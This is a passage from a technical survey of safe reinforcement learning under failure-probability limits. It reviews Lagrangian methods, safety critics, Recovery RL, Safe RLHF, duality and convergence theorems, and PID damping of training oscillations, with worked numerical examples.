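with the actions now drawn from the old policy. With an exact critic, the average advantage of a policy's own actions is zero, so the bracket reduces to the measured violation, F̂ − δ. But the sign is wrong. Gradient descent on the Lagrangian adds the bracket to λ, whereas the printed formula lowers the price of failure whenever the agent fails too often. The experiments can't show which sign the code used, because the method also reduces failures in a way that doesn't involve λ.

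### Rejecting risky actions

While the agent collects data, the program draws an action from the policy and accepts it only if the critic's prediction is at most

ε = (1 − γ)(δ − F̂)

The algorithm starts with F̂ = δ, so the first threshold is zero. With a limit of 3% and γ = 0.99, the threshold after later epochs (rounds of data collection and updates) depends on the failure rate in the previous one:

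| Failure rate in the last epoch | Threshold for the next |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0003 |
| 3% | 0 |
| 10% | −0.0007 |

After any epoch over the limit, the threshold is negative, so no action can pass. Even after an epoch without failures, an action passes only if its predicted failure probability is at most 3 in 10,000, a hundredth of the limit.

The program draws up to 100 actions and, if none passes the threshold, takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. According to the description of the implementation, it also takes the lowest-risk action when several pass. If the code follows that description, the threshold has no effect, and the agent always takes the action with the lowest predicted risk among 100 that its policy proposes. The pseudocode instead accepts the first action that passes.

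Either way, the measured failure rate is that of the policy and the filter together. The policy could fail more often if the designer later ran it without the filter.

### Five simulated tasks

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, with episodes of 500 steps and four random seeds. In two tasks, a point or a car had to reach a goal without spending too long in traps. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block without toplling it or without pushing it out of a marked area. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling, starting from a controller that could already make it stand.

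Conservative Safety Critics compares its method with an unconstrained algorithm, the same algorithm with a fixed penalty of 10 per failure, constrained policy optimisation (which enforces an approximate cost limit at each update), and a method that estimates safety with 20 critics. The main results are for a failure limit of 3%. Conservative Safety Critics reduced the rate of failures during training by up to 50% compared with the earlier methods, with comparable or better reward.

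Constrained policy optimisation and the method with 20 critics also came close to zero failures eventually, but Conservative Safety Critics got there much sooner. Stricter limits reduced failures and slowed learning.

Quite a few failures still occurred with the limit set to 0. The critic starts with no examples of failure, so its predictions become useful only after the agent has failed. Average failures fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. In the car task, adding 1,000 recorded steps labelled safe or unsafe before training lowered the failure rate further.

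None of the comparisons removes one part of the method at a time, so the reduction could come mostly from choosing the safest of 100 actions, with the conservative loss and the multiplier adding little.

### Putting numbers into the theorems

The paper also offers a guarantee for every policy update. With high probability, the new policy's failure probability satisfies

F(θ_new) ≤ δ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2D) · γ · A_max/(1 − γ)²

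Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the advantage, and D is the bound on policy change. A_max is the size of the largest average advantage in any state, and the only general bound the paper gives for it is 2.

With the experiments' own settings, γ = 0.99 and D = 0.01, the last term is

√0.02 × 0.99 × 2/0.0001 ≈ 2,800

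A probability is never more than 1, so a bound in the thousands is uninformative. To bring the term down to one percentage point, D would have to be about 10⁻¹³, and the policy would barely change. A smaller A_max wouldn't fix this either, since the term would still be 14 if no state had an average advantage above 0.01.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues rely on the overestimate Δ to cancel the last term, which requires Δ to be more than 28. But if predictions stay between 0 and 1, the estimated and true advantages both lie between −1 and 1, so Δ can't exceed 2, however large α is.

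The proof also assumes that every action the agent takes passes the rejection threshold, which is impossible after an epoch over the limit if predictions are non-negative. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold early in training, when the critic is inaccurate, but say that it holds for most of training. Their measured failure rates support the claim that the agent was usually within the limit, but not the theorem, because it would allow almost any failure rate.

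The stated sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of samples. This is probably a mistake, because the usual rate is 1/√N and the proof of a later theorem in the same paper uses that rate. At 1/√N, a hundred times as many samples reduce the error only by a factor of ten.

The second theorem bounds the gap between the policy's return and the best return after T updates. One term in the bound is proportional to the sum of the multipliers so far, divided by T. Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue that this sum stays bounded because λ strictly decreases. But the correct dual step raises λ whenever the agent exceeds the limit, and the misprinted one raises it whenever the agent is below the limit, so neither guarantees a decrease. Even a strict decrease wouldn't be enough to bound the sum. If λ fell from 50 towards 40, the sum would grow by at least 40 per update, and the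 average would never fall below 40. λ normally levels off above zero in this way when the limit restricts the policy, because the best multiplier is then usually positive. With the same settings, the bound multiplies this average by about 5,600 divided by the step size.

According to the third theorem, total failures grow only as the square root of the number of steps if the limit shrinks over time. The proof drops the terms with Δ and A_max from the sum, which is valid only if Δ is large enough to cancel the other term. Δ is never that large at these settings, and the remainder grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

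### Failing somewhere else first

A critic needs examples of failure to learn from, and Srinivasan and colleagues try to collect them where failures do little harm. In their method, SQRL, the agent first learns an easier task and trains the critic in a setting that tolerates failures, such as a simulator. It then learns the real task with the critic fixed. At each step, the agent samples several actions, discards those whose predicted failure probability exceeds a threshold and chooses among the rest. If none is left, it takes the action with the lowest predicted probability. A Lagrange multiplier also penalises the policy for proposing risky actions.

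They prove that every policy in the second phase stays within the threshold, but the assumptions are strong:

- The critic is exact for every state and action that the agent meets in the second phase.
- A safe action exists in every safe state.
- Any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above the threshold.

The last one rules out a floor on which any step has a 1% chance of causing a fall, if the threshold is 5%.

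In a simulated navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell in about 1% of episodes during the second phase. A simulated four-legged robot, trained first to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then at 0.4, fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as with an unconstrained algorithm. A robot hand trained to rotate a cube dropped it least often with SQRL, but rotated it better with the unconstrained algorithm. These rates exclude failures in the first phase.

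Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al.) uses no multiplier. It trains a task policy only to earn reward and a recovery policy only to lower the risk that the critic predicts. The recovery policy takes over whenever the task policy proposes an action whose predicted risk exceeds the threshold. The program then records the outcome as if the proposed action had been executed. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely completed the task, because it couldn't connect its proposals with their results.

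Recovery RL pretrains its critic and recovery policy on recorded violations, which the experimenters produced deliberately, for example by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. They compared it with five other methods, including plain Lagrangian training, SQRL and a fixed penalty, by the ratio of successes to violations over the whole of training. All of these methods except the fixed penalty used the same pretrained critic. In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a real surgical robot it was three times as high, though with only three runs per method.

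Since most of the methods shared a critic, this is good evidence that a separate recovery policy made better use of the predictions than a multiplier did. But this advantage depends on the agent being able to recover. In tasks that involved lifting a block out of a cluster, a recovery policy that planned with a learned model did well, while one without a model did much worse. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had predicted the danger but the agent could not escape it.

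The methods differ in which failures they try to limit and which they need first:

| Method | Failures it tries to limit | Failures it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual training without a critic | Those of the final policy | Enough to raise λ to its working level |
| Conservative Safety Critics | All failures during training | Those of the early episodes |
| SQRL | Those in the second phase | Those on the easier task |
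| Recovery RL | All failures after the recorded ones | Deliberate or previously recorded violations |

A designer with a good simulator can tolerate any entry in the last column. For a machine that must not fall even once, SQRL and Recovery RL are more suitable, provided that the failures from a simulator or another task resemble the real ones.

### Language models: limits on average harm

For a language model, each prompt is a starting state, each response is an episode, and a harmful response is a failure. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the responses, and the language model is trained to produce responses that score higher. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) added a constraint on harm. They trained a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a cost model on separate judgements of harm. The cost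 model is a learned predictor of failure, but it scores a finished response. Its scores should be positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

Safe RLHF first writes the constraint as a cost of at most zero for every response. Since reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, it limits the average cost instead, with an adjustable margin described as controlling the probability of harmful responses. The margin controls that probability only indirectly. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1 and the model passes with a margin of zero, although 10% of its responses are harmful. Scoring each response as 1 if harmful and 0 otherwise would make the average equal the probability of harm, as judged by the cost model.

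The multiplier rises and falls with a moving average of the cost. After three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, the share of harmful responses on a test set fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human labels. In a single-round comparison, none of seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, matched the adjusted multiplier. The multiplier was not the only cause of the fall over three rounds, because between rounds researchers searched for prompts that still produced harmful responses and added them to the training data.

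Most successors still limit the average. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that take images, updates the logarithm of λ:

ln λ ← ln λ + η · λ · (average cost)

This keeps λ above zero without a floor. The change in λ is roughly proportional to λ², so when λ falls to a tenth of its former value, it responds about a hundred times more slowly to new violations. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes the same limit on average cost but proposes a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. It also describes RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the distribution of costs, not only the average.

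### High confidence in an average

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test of the model before release. They set aside some prompts, train on the others, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost from its responses to the held-out prompts. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the earlier model. To make the model more likely to pass, training uses a stricter constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost.

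Suppose the limit is zero, and 1,000 held-out responses have an average cost of −0.10 with a standard deviation of 2. The 95% upper bound is −0.10 + 1.65 × 2/√1,000, or about 0.004, so the model fails the test. With the same average and standard deviation over 2,000 responses, the bound is −0.026 and the model passes.

The confidence level is the probability that the procedure doesn't release a model whose average cost is over the limit, not the probability that a response is harmless. The model with one harmful response in ten could pass this test with enough prompts. If the cost model misjudges harm, the guarantee applies to the predicted cost rather than the actual harm. Developers could apply the same kind of test to a yes-or-no harm score, which would bound the probability of harm directly.

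### A limit on the share of examples that get worse

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) states a chance constraint for language models, but for supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The method starts with a model trained to give safe responses and a set of prompts with safe answers. During further training, at most 5% of these answers may lose more than about 10% of their probability.

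A yes-or-no count has no useful gradient, so the method replaces it with a ramp that is never below the count. If z is the fall in the log-probability of a safe answer, the ramp in the main experiments is max(0, 1 + 10(z − 0.1)), which simplifies to 10z when the answer has become less probable and to 0 otherwise. The training constraint therefore limits the average fall to 0.005, with improvements counted as zero. Meeting it guarantees the 5% limit on the example set, because with an average that small, no more than 5% of the falls can exceed 0.1. This limit on the average is stricter than the chance constraint.

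At each update, the method uses a formula to find the smallest gradient correction that prevents a constraint violation. This replaces a running multiplier, so the penalty doesn't have to build up through past violations. The method roughly doubles the training time. The formula's guarantee holds only for exact gradients, whereas training estimates them from small batches.

In the main experiments, half of the fine-tuning data consisted of harmful examples. The table shows the share of 700 held-out harmful prompts that drew a harmful response when the fine-tuning task was to classify the sentiment of film reviews:

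| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on that task fell by only one or two percentage points, but on school mathematics the constrained Qwen model's accuracy was 26.7% rather than 63.3%. The main comparison also doesn't include a version that limits the plain average with the same gradient correction, so the benefit of the stricter constraint remains uncertain.

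The constraint kept both models about as safe as they were before fine-tuning. But the 5% limit applies to the share of safe answers that become less probable, not to the share of responses that are harmful. The Llama model could therefore satisfy such a limit and still respond harmfully to more than three quarters of the test prompts.

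## What is proved about duality and convergence

Primal-dual training can find the best permitted policy only if that policy maximises the penalised reward for some value of λ, which it does when the duality gap is zero. If the gap is positive, the policies that maximise the penalised reward can fall on either side of the limit and exclude the best permitted one. In the warehouse example, the gap was 0.73 when the robot had to commit to one route and zero when it could choose its route at random.

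### Why mixing policies closes the gap

Let P(δ) be the highest return that any policy can earn under a failure limit of δ. For each multiplier λ, draw the line of slope λ that rests on top of the graph of P, and let d(λ) be its height at the chosen limit. The duality gap is the vertical distance at that limit between the graph and the lowest of these lines. If the graph is concave, meaning that it bends only downwards, one of the lines touches it there and the gap is zero.

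Paternain and colleagues prove that P, the best achievable return as a function of the failure limit, is concave when the agent may randomise. Suppose the best policy under a 2% limit earns 7 and the best policy under an 8% limit earns 9. An agent that tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between them fails with probability at most 5% and earns 8 on average, so P(5%) is at least 8. The same argument works for any two limits and for biased coins, so the graph of P never falls below the line segment joining two of its points. If rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds, the duality gap is therefore zero.

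The agent doesn't have to remember how the coin landed. A policy's *occupation measure* is the share of its discounted time it spends on each combination of state and action. The return and the average safety are both weighted sums of these shares, and for any two policies there is a third whose shares are the average of theirs. Suppose one policy spends 9% of its time at a junction, where it turns left, and another spends 3% of its time there and turns right. The third policy spends 4.5% of its time turning left and 1.5% turning right, so at the junction it turns left three times out of four, even though the coin was fair.

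The proof covers discounted tasks that never end. It extends to episodic tasks if episode length follows a geometric distribution, because the two settings are then equivalent. With a fixed time limit, the state has to include the step number, because the best action can depend on how much time is left.

### Joint chance constraints and the memory of failure

The theorem concerns average safety, but the mixing argument also applies to a joint chance constraint. Choosing between two policies by a coin toss before each episode averages both their failure probabilities and their returns. A single policy that sees the state and the step number can match any such mixture, though it also needs the "has failed" flag if episodes continue after failure.

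A small example shows that the duality gap can be positive without the flag. A robot passes the forbidden walkway twice in each episode. Each time, it can enter and earn 10 or stay out and earn nothing, and an episode counts as failed whether it enters once or twice. The limit is 5%. With the flag, the robot can enter on the first pass in 5% of episodes, and on the second pass only if it has already entered. It then earns 1 on average. Without the flag, its two choices are independent, and its best policy is to enter with a probability of 2.5% on each pass, which earns 0.51 on average. The lowest value of the dual function is 1 in both cases, so the duality gap is zero with the flag and 0.49 without it.

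Chen and colleagues study policies without the flag and prove that their duality gap is at most

λ_sur · δT/(T + 1)

This is the same expression that bounds the return lost to the Boole surrogate. In the example, T is 2 and λ_sur is 30, so the bound is 1, about twice the actual gap. The bound is tighter when the limit is easy to meet, because λ_sur is then small, but it doesn't prove that any λ leads to the best policy.

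Closing the gap isn't always an improvement, because all the extra return in the example comes from entering the walkway a second time in episodes that have already failed.

### The error from a neural network

A neural network can only approximate most policies. Let ε be the approximation error, measured as the largest total difference in action probabilities in any state. Paternain and colleagues prove that restricting the agent to such a network lowers the minimum of the dual function by at most

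(B + λ) · ε/(1 − γ)

where B is the largest reward per step and λ is the best multiplier for a slightly tightened problem. The published formula appears to be missing a second factor of 1/(1 − γ), because the proof measures the error in shares of time and doesn't convert it back into total return.

In an example without constraints, an agent earns 1 per step with γ = 0.99, so its best return is 100. A slip leads to a dead end without reward, and the agent's network can't reduce the probability of a slip below 0.0005 per step, which makes ε equal to 0.001. The agent's expected return is then 95.3, a loss of 4.7. The published formula allows a loss of at most 0.1, while the version with (1 − γ)² allows up to 10. The main conclusion still holds with the corrected formula, since a rich enough network can make the error arbitrarily small.

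A simpler bound holds for failure probabilities. Two policies that differ by ε in every state can be made to choose the same action except with probability ε/2 per step. Over 100 steps, their failure probabilities therefore differ by at most 50ε. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 percentage points, ε must be no more than 0.00002.

### The right multiplier and the wrong policy

A zero gap guarantees that the best permitted policy is among the policies that maximise the Lagrangian at λ*, but other policies may tie with it. At the courier's λ* of 40, every probability p of taking the shortcut gives the same Lagrangian value, so the constraint is needed to single out p = 0.5. Training the policy perfectly with λ fixed at exactly λ* could produce a courier that always takes the shortcut, earns 10 and crashes twice as often as the limit allows, or one that never takes the shortcut and earns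 6.

The courier has to randomise because it has only two routes, and neither fails in exactly 5% of trips. In *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) prove that randomising between two actions in each state is enough much more generally. Some optimal policy is a *flipping-based policy*, which tosses a biased coin between two candidate actions, with the candidates and the bias chosen according to the state. The proof mainly assumes that the reward and the system's motion are continuous.

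We can plot each action available in a state as a point, with its probability of staying safe on the horizontal axis and its expected return on the vertical axis. A random choice between actions gives a weighted average of their points. The best average at a given safety level lies on the upper edge of the region these averages fill. Each straight segment of that edge has an action at either end, so mixing at most two actions is enough to reach any point on it.

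For example, suppose action A never fails and earns 6, B fails 10% of the time and earns 10, and C fails 4% of the time and earns 7. Under a 5% limit, C is the best single action. Choosing between A and B with a fair coin flip fails 5% of the time and earns 8 on average.

Shen and colleagues require the probability of staying safe for the next T steps to be at least 1 − δ from every safe state the agent reaches, rather than limiting F(θ). Because this limit applies afresh at each step, the agent may need to toss a coin in many states. With a single limit on the whole episode and finitely many states and actions, the agent needs only one toss, before the start, to choose between two deterministic policies. Shen and colleagues also adapted constrained policy optimisation to train flipping-based policies, and report better performance on Safety Gym tasks under the same safety limits.

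Choosing a policy by coin toss can be hard to accept in a safety-critical system. The courier's 5% failure probability is an average over trips with a known 10% risk and trips with none. The chance constraint doesn't distinguish this from a 5% risk on every trip.

### Convergence to a local optimum

Chow and colleagues proved convergence for chance constraints directly, and also for limits on conditional value-at-risk. Their algorithm converges to a single policy when it uses the separated step sizes described earlier, in which the multiplier changes slowest.

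The policy is only locally optimal. No small change improves it, but a very different policy might get much more reward. For example, a robot that has learned to stay near its charging point could be at a local optimum if every policy that goes slightly further crashes more often without reaching the goal. The theorem also gives no convergence rate, so it can't be used to predict how long training takes.

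The courier example also fails a condition of the standard theorems for separate timescales, which require the settled policy to change continuously with λ. The courier's best policy is p = 1 when λ is below 40 and p = 0 when it is above 40, so a policy that always follows the current multiplier closely never settles at 0.5.

### Bounds on the multiplier

A global guarantee is possible if every policy step comes close to the true maximum of the Lagrangian. Under this assumption, Chen and colleagues prove that, after k multiplier steps,

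E[d(λ_best)] − D* ≤ (λ₀ − λ*)²/(2ηk) + η(1 − δ)²/2 + ε

D* is the lowest value of the dual function, λ₀ is the starting multiplier, λ_best is the best multiplier so far, and η is the multiplier's step size. ε is now the largest shortfall in the policy step. The first term is what remains of the initial distance, and it shrinks with more steps. The second term comes from the noise in single-episode updates and shrinks only with a smaller η.

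For the courier, with λ₀ = 0 and the best choice of η, the first two terms add up to 38/√k. Getting within 0.1 of the minimum takes about 144,000 multiplier steps, and the policy must be almost fully optimised before each one. The bound is pessimistic because the proof treats every multiplier step as if it followed a failure. The courier fails in at most 10% of trips, and safe trips change λ much less. Using the average squared step instead reduces the number of steps to about 15,000.

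Paternain and colleagues prove a similar bound for average safety, assuming that the learning algorithm always ends within β of the best Lagrangian value. Their noise term is ηB/2, where η is the step size and B should bound the squared difference between a policy's safety score and the required score. The published B is instead based on how far a policy can exceed the required score, although a policy can fall short of it by far more. For their navigation task, with γ = 0.95 and a required score just below the maximum of 20, B should be about 400 for each obstacle. With their experiment's step size of 0.05, the noise term is then 10 per obstacle in the worst case.

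In practice, a program can't identify the best multiplier because it can't compute d(λ), but it can use the average multiplier instead. The proof by Chen and colleagues bounds the average of d(λ) over all steps, and because d is convex, its value at the average multiplier is no higher than that average. But even an exact λ* does not determine p, so the courier's problem remains.

### Bounds on the average policy

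Chen and colleagues therefore prove two further theorems about the policies themselves. In the long run, the average return over all policies in the training run is at least the best permitted return minus η(1 − δ)²/2 + ε. Their average failure probability is at most δ.

The second theorem follows from the multiplier's running count of excess failures, described earlier. The floor at zero can only make λ higher than that count, so after k episodes

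failures/k ≤ δ + (λ_k − λ₀)/(ηk)

If λ stays bounded, the last term goes to zero. For the courier, with η = 1, it falls from five percentage points after 800 rounds to 0.05 percentage points after 80,000, if λ is still around 40.

This inequality holds whatever the policy does, so it also applies to the practical method with one policy step per round. The proofs use the assumption of near-exact policy steps to keep λ from growing and to guarantee the return. The experiments described earlier used single policy steps, so their good results don't test these theorems.

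### Why an average can hide violations

Suppose the courier's policy swings between always and never taking the shortcut, and spends half its time at each extreme. The average failure probability is 5%, as the theorem guarantees, and the average return is 8. But half of the individual policies crash on 10% of trips, and training may stop at one of them.

A designer can get the policies' average performance by keeping them all and drawing one at random. If the courier draws a new policy for each trip, it crashes on 5% of trips, but if it draws once and keeps that policy, it has an even chance of crashing on 10% of its trips. Lu and colleagues object to mixtures because the constraint holds only on average over the draw.

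Storage is another obstacle. A network with a million weights takes up about 4 megabytes, so 250,000 of them need about a terabyte. Averaging the weights into a single network doesn't help, because a network's behaviour isn't a linear function of its weights. Averaging would work for the courier, but only because its policy is a single probability.

### How regularisation singles out one policy

To guarantee that training ends with a good policy, an algorithm has to remove the ties at λ*. One way is to add a small quadratic term in the multiplier to the Lagrangian:

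L_ω(θ, λ) = J(θ) − λ · (F(θ) − δ) + (ω/2) · λ²

For any policy, the λ that minimises this expression is (F(θ) − δ)/ω if the policy exceeds the limit and zero otherwise. The multiplier therefore depends on the current violation, not on accumulated past violations. Substituting it back gives J(θ) − (F(θ) − δ)²/(2ω) for policies over the limit, so the penalty grows with the square of the violation.

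The courier now has a single best policy, p = 0.5 + 400ω. With ω = 0.0001, it takes the shortcut on 54% of trips, crashes on 5.4% and earns 8.16. The multiplier is still 40, but it stays there only if the policy exceeds the limit by 0.4 percentage points. In general, the violation is about ω times the best multiplier. A designer can cancel the violation by tightening the limit. If the formula uses a limit of 4.6%, the courier crashes on exactly 5% of trips.

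The entropy bonus described earlier also removes the ties. Its bias mainly lowers return rather than adding failures, because the bonus encourages the agent to take some lower-return actions.

### Single policies and deterministic policies

Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use the quadratic term and prove that the final policy is close to the best one. Their algorithm, C-PG, takes one policy step and one multiplier step per round. It allows several constraints, as well as continuous states and actions.

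The proof assumes that the Lagrangian has a saddle point, where neither the policy nor the multiplier can be improved while the other is fixed. This implies a zero duality gap. The proof also requires smooth costs and unbiased gradient estimates with bounded variance. The most demanding assumption is *gradient domination*, which means that wherever the policy gradient is small, the Lagrangian is within a fixed error of being close to its best value for the given multiplier λ. This rules out poor local optima. It holds for some tabular policies, which store separate parameters for each state, but is hard to check for a deep network.

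If ε is the permitted error in both the return and the constraint, the number of rounds grows as 1/ε⁴ under the strongest form of gradient domination and as 1/ε⁶ under the weakest, ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem requires only one episode per gradient estimate, so halving the error takes between 16 and 64 times as many episodes. With exact gradients, the number of rounds grows more slowly, at a rate between 1/ε and 1/ε².

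C-PG can also produce a deterministic policy, which is easier to inspect and trace. During training, the program adds random noise either to each action or, once per episode, to the policy's parameters, then switches the noise off when training ends. Montenegro and colleagues prove that, under further smoothness conditions, the resulting policy converges to the best deterministic one. That policy can still earn less than the best randomised policy. In the courier's problem, it earns 6 instead of 8.

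Switching off the noise can also cause failures. For example, a small drone's policy might aim straight at a wire, while noise in the policy's parameters shifts each flight sideways with a standard deviation of one metre. If the drone crashes whenever its centre passes within 5 centimetres of the wire, it crashes on 4% of flights with the noise, which meets a 5% limit, and on every flight without it.

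The smoothness conditions exclude this case because they require the expected cost of the deterministic policy to change gradually with its parameters, whereas the drone's failure probability jumps from 1 to 0 as its course moves past the 5-centimetre mark. Enough wind would smooth out the jump, but in a nearly predictable environment a yes-or-no failure signal is likely to violate these conditions. The designer should therefore test the policy again after switching off its noise.

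### Faster rates under narrower conditions

Lu and colleagues combine the entropy bonus with the quadratic term. Their algorithm first finds a good multiplier, then trains a new policy with that multiplier fixed. Training the policy separately works because the entropy bonus makes the optimal policy unique.

The number of policy-gradient evaluations depends on how thoroughly the algorithm trains the policy between multiplier steps. The table gives the rates without logarithmic factors:

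| Policy steps per multiplier step | Evaluations needed for error ε | Increase when ε is halved |
|---|---|---|
| One, from any starting policy | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times |
| One, from a trained starting policy | 1/ε³·⁵ | 11 times |
| Two, from a trained starting policy | 1/ε²·⁷⁵ | 7 times |
| Enough for a nearly exact solution | 1/ε² | 4 times |

The trained starting policy must be close to the best one for the first multiplier, which is zero, so the algorithm first learns a policy that ignores the limit. In the courier example, this policy takes the shortcut nearly every time. In a simulator this only uses computing time, but a real machine would start with the most dangerous policy.

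These rates hold for problems with finitely many states and actions, when the value of each policy is known exactly. They count gradient evaluations, so they can't be compared directly with the episode counts for C-PG, which account for sampling noise. The 1/ε³·⁵ rate extends to policies built from a fixed set of features with adjustable weights, if the features can represent the value of each action to within an error proportional to ε⁴. The theory doesn't cover deep networks, which learn their own features.

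The convergence rates also involve large constants. In the simplest version of the algorithm, without the quadratic term, the step size for the multiplier λ of a single constraint is τ(1 − γ)³, where τ is the weight of the entropy bonus. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the step size is 10⁻⁸. A violation can be at most 100 in this setting, so λ changes by at most 10⁻⁶ per step.

Lu and colleagues compared their one-step version with five earlier methods on a small problem, after tuning every method by grid search. The one-step version approached zero violation and the best return fastest, and it did not oscillate. They leave tests on large control tasks to future work.

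### Which results apply to a failure probability

The results differ in the constraint they cover and in what they return:

| Result | Constraint | Policy step | What the theorem covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues | Chance constraint or conditional value-at-risk | Small steps, faster than the multiplier's | A single, locally optimal policy |
| Paternain and colleagues | Average safety | Nearly exact | The multiplier |
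| Chen and colleagues | Joint chance constraint | Nearly exact | The multiplier and the average over all policies |
| Montenegro and colleagues | Expected cost | One noisy step | The final policy |
| Lu and colleagues | Discounted expected cost | One or more exact steps | The final policy |

The first and third results apply directly to failure probabilities. The bound for average safety applies to them with either the Boole surrogate, which imposes a stricter limit, or a failure cost that counts each failed episode once.

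The theory behind C-PG allows undiscounted costs when episodes have a time limit. When the state includes the "has failed" flag, a failure probability is such a cost, so the theorem for randomised policies applies if gradient domination and the other assumptions hold. The theorem for deterministic policies applies only if the environment is random enough to smooth out the failure signal.

The result of Lu and colleagues requires a discount factor below 1, and an ordinary discounted failure count gives too little weight to late failures. In episodes with a time limit T, the program can avoid this problem by giving a safety reward of 1 at step T if there has been no failure, and 0 otherwise. The expected discounted reward is then γᵀ(1 − F), so requiring it to be at least γᵀ(1 − δ) is equivalent to the original limit, F ≤ δ. An error of ε in the expected discounted reward becomes an error of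 ε/γᵀ in the failure probability. With T = 100, the error grows by a factor of 2.7 for γ = 0.99 and 169 for γ = 0.95.

This construction needs both the flag and the step number in the state, and no episode starts at step 50 or with a failure already recorded. The enlarged problem therefore breaks an assumption made in many earlier proofs for final policies, that an episode can start in any state. The theory of Lu and colleagues is especially useful here because it doesn't need that assumption.

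Rare failures also require higher accuracy. An error of one percentage point in the constraint is harmless if the limit is 30%, but it doubles the permitted failure probability if the limit is 1%. An error of 0.1 percentage points means ε = 0.001 before any correction for discounting, which makes 1/ε² a million and 1/ε³·⁵ about 30 billion.

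## Why training oscillates and how it is damped

The theorems about final policies depend on conditions that practical training rarely meets. In many runs, the policy keeps moving back and forth across the failure limit without settling.

Training oscillates because the multiplier λ adds up past violations. It rises while the agent fails too often, so it peaks just as the policy comes back within the limit. The high penalty then makes the policy more cautious than necessary. λ falls while the policy is too cautious, and it is lowest when the failure probability climbs back to the limit.

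### The courier's circle

The courier's best policy takes the shortcut with probability p = 0.5, and the matching multiplier is λ = 40. The gradient for p is 4 − 0.1λ, and the violation is 0.1p − 0.05. Suppose that each round measures the crash probability exactly, that both step sizes are 1, and that both updates use the values from the start of the round. With x = p − 0.5 and y = λ − 40, one round is

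x ← x − 0.1y

y ← y + 0.1x

The table follows a courier that starts at p = 0.6 with exactly the right multiplier:

| Step | Probability of the shortcut | Crash probability | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 6.0% | 40.00 |
| 16 | 0.497 | 5.0% | 40.11 |
| 32 | 0.383 | 3.8% | 39.99 |
| 47 | 0.496 | 5.0% | 39.87 |
| 63 | 0.637 | 6.4% | 40.00 |

At step 16, the courier's crash probability has just fallen to the limit, but λ is at its peak, so p keeps falling. At step 47, the crash probability has risen back to the limit, but λ is at its lowest, so p keeps rising.

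Each step moves the point (x, y) by a tenth of its distance from the centre, at right angles to the line joining it to the centre. This turns the point by 5.7 degrees, so a full circle takes about 63 steps. By Pythagoras, it also multiplies the distance by √1.01, so the circle widens by about 0.5% per step, or 37% per cycle. After about 340 steps, p reaches 0, and the courier then swings between always and never taking the shortcut about once every 64 steps, while λ stays between 39.5 and 40.5.

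Smaller steps slow the growth of the oscillation but don't stop it. With both step sizes halved, each cycle takes 126 steps and widens the oscillation by 17%. Updating λ from fresh episodes after each policy step stops the oscillation from growing but doesn't shrink it.

A multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy, as in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, doesn't help the courier either. With a multiplier step size of 0.01, the cycle is ten times as long and the courier spends about 300 rounds at a time above the limit.

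The courier is an extreme case because its Lagrangian is linear in p. In many problems, each further increase in caution reduces reward by more than the last, and this curvature damps the oscillations. Platt and Barr showed in 1988 that enough curvature makes the two updates converge, though they may still oscillate on the way.

### Adding a term for the present violation

The friction can also come from the multiplier. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, add a term proportional to the current violation:

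λ = I + K_P · (F − δ)

I is the old running sum, and K_P is the *proportional gain*. With a gain of 20, a violation of one percentage point raises λ by 0.2 at once, whereas the running sum would take 20 rounds to add as much. The extra term disappears as soon as the violation ends.

For the courier, let i = I − 40. In continuous time, x changes at the rate −0.1 · (i + 0.1 · K_P · x), and i changes at the rate 0.1x. Differentiating the first rate and substituting the second gives

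x″ + 0.01 · K_P · x′ + 0.01 · x = 0

This is the equation of a weight on a spring, where 0.01 · K_P is the friction coefficient. Without the proportional term there is no friction, and the weight oscillates forever. *Critical damping* is the smallest amount of friction that stops the oscillation. It occurs when the friction coefficient is twice the square root of the spring coefficient, so 0.01 · K_P = 2 · √0.01 = 0.2, and K_P = 20.

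The same gain is critical for unit steps. Other gains give very different behaviour near the solution:

| Proportional gain | What happens to a small deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 | Circles and grows by 0.5% a step |
| 1 | Circles without growing or shrinking |
| 5 | Circles and shrinks by 2% a step |
| 20 | Stops circling and eventually shrinks by about 10% a step |
| 100 | Doesn't circle, but eventually shrinks by only 1% a step |
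| Above about 200 | Jumps from side to side with growing swings |

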